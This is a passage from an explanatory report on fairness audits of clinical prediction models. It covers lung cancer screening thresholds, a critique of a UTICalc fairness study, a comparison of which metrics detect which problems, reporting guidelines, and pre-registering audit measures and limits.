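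The second model selected people for lung cancer scans. At a threshold of 1.5%, it flagged just under 5% of people and slightly narrowed the gap between the most and least deprived fifths of the population, from 42 to 38 per 10,000. The researchers then supposed that the health service could scan only 3%. It would have to choose between maximising the total benefit and helping the most deprived fifth more by giving them a lower threshold than everyone else. Among the best compromises, the total benefit varied by only 0.8 per 10,000, while the benefit to the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2, so giving that group priority would have reduced the total only slightly.

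The measure depends on good estimates of the treatment's effect and assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. The formula allows a different λ for each group, but an auditor would need trials with enough people from every group to estimate these values.

### Equal opportunity and the consequences for children

A fairness metric can improve without clear evidence that patients benefit. UTICalc, a calculator already in use, is an example. It estimates the chance that a feverish child under two has a urinary tract infection. If the chance is at least 2%, it recommends collecting urine through a catheter, which is uncomfortable. The first version used race as an input. The third version instead uses the child's history of infections and the duration of the fever.

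Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, compared these versions on test records of 292 children. The gap in true positive rates between Black children and others fell from 0.44 to 0.14. The researchers then built a decision tree that follows each child from the catheter through antibiotics to the result, and valued each path by its cost. The average value, or expected utility, was 0.950 with either version. The difference in expected utility between the groups fell from 0.015 to 0.007, which the researchers report as not significant (p = 0.44).

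A decision tree needs accurate probabilities, so the study also measured calibration error in each group. Recalibrating the scores hardly changed the comparison of expected utility.

Individual recommendations changed much more than the averages:

| | Catheter newly recommended | Catheter no longer recommended | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black children | 27 | 7 | 78 |
| Other children | 8 | 35 | 137 |

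Anderson and colleagues conclude that fairer predictions did not lead to fairer outcomes. Their results show that predictions and outcomes need separate fairness checks, but they are weak evidence that the outcomes stayed the same. The utilities count only money, so a child's discomfort or the lasting harm of a missed infection matters only if it adds to medical bills. The researchers also tuned the costs so that using a catheter and waiting are equally good at a risk of 2%, so changing the recommendation for a child close to that threshold barely affects the average utility. The reported improvement in the gap is about three times its standard deviation, which is hard to reconcile with a p-value of 0.44.

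The table of changed recommendations may be the most useful part for other auditors. It shows that the new version would put more Black children and fewer other children through the procedure, which neither the equal opportunity gap nor the expected utility reveals.

### Which measure detects which problem

Each column shows whether one measure would reveal the problem in each hospital example. Net benefit reveals the problem if the model does no better in some group than treating everyone or nobody.

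| Problem | True and false positive rates | Balanced error rate | AUC in each group | Calibration curve for each group | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores too high in A and too low in B | No | No | No | Yes | At 5% and 40%, but not at 20% |
| B's scores halved | At 25%, but not at 20% | At 25%, but not at 20% | No | Yes | At 25%, but not at 20% |
| Everyone in A scored at A's base rate, B's scores accurate | Yes, at 20% | Yes, at 20% | Yes | No | Yes, at 20% |
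| More false alarms in A, more missed events in B | Yes | No | No | Yes | Not at 20% |
| Wrong label, such as cost in place of illness | No | No | No | No | No |
| No fault: accurate scores, but more high-risk patients in B | Misleading gap | No gap | Almost no gap | No gap | No problem at 20% |

(In the fourth row, both groups share the same two scores.)

Every column relies on the recorded outcome, so the auditor has to repeat the checks with a second outcome to find a wrong label. The last row shows why auditors need to read error rates together with calibration.

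### What reporting guidelines require

Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, set out the main reporting guideline for medical prediction models, a checklist of 27 items. Several of them bear on a fairness audit. Researchers should report:

- performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups
- every measure and plot they used, and why
- how they chose any threshold
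- whether they assessed the outcome in the same way across social groups
- any recalibration, including for particular groups
- where to find the study's protocol and registration, or that none exists

The checklist doesn't specify which measures to use, so a study could arguably comply by reporting only true positive rates by race, with confidence intervals and a reason for the choice. Collins and colleagues state that the guideline covers how to report research, not how to develop or evaluate a model. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a companion tool for judging quality, with 16 questions about a model's development and 18 about its evaluation.

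Published studies fall well short of even these requirements. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that none of 45 prominent articles on heart disease and Covid-19 evaluated a fairness metric. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* found that 8 of 121 studies reported performance by subgroup or tried to reduce bias.

Studies that examine fairness often leave out information readers need to interpret the results. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* covers 87 such studies, of which 83% gave the size of each subgroup, but only 44% gave any measure of uncertainty for subgroup results and 36% reported the threshold and how they chose it. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024) counted 184 uses of metrics that compare performance between groups, but only 9 assessments that took calibration into account.

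### Choosing measures before seeing the results

A longer list of measures makes it easier for a developer to publish only the one that looks best. Three of the four models of colorectal cancer recurrence each had the smallest gap on a different measure, so a supporter of any of those three could have cited a measure in its favor. Critics can be selective too, since almost any useful model has a large gap on some measure when base rates differ.

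Requiring a single metric would not solve this, because the developer could still choose which one. Researchers running clinical trials face the same temptation, so they register one primary outcome before they see any results. Van Calster and colleagues likewise recommend publishing protocols in advance and sharing code, to prevent what they call "performance hacking". The protocol for a fairness audit should name the groups, the measures, the thresholds, and the largest acceptable gap or lowest acceptable performance on each measure. It should also name one measure as primary, based on how people will use the score.

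An auditor who chooses a primary measure still reports the others and has to explain any that miss their limits, whereas some software asks users to pick a single metric. The report should also include unplanned findings, labelled as unplanned. Amsterdam's developers had not thought to check full-time parents, and a strict rule against additions would have kept that group's disadvantage out of the report.

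Setting limits in advance doesn't guarantee that they're sensible. The range the cancer audit's clinical leaders agreed on would have allowed about 280 more missed deaths among white patients. Stating a limit as a number of people makes such consequences easier to see. It also helps if the people the model affects have a say in the limits, since a developer who sets them alone can make them easy to meet.

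Managers don't need to read every table, as long as the summary gives the primary result and any result outside its limits. Suppose the hospital decided in advance that, in each group, its model must flag at least 75% of complications and have an observed-to-expected ratio between 0.9 and 1.1. The original model flags 80% in both groups, which meets the first limit, but its ratios of 0.72 and 1.24 fall outside the second. The auditor could tell the managers that the model is acceptable for assigning monitoring at a 20% threshold, but that doctors should not quote its risks to patients or use them to choose candidates for surgery until somebody corrects the scores in both groups.
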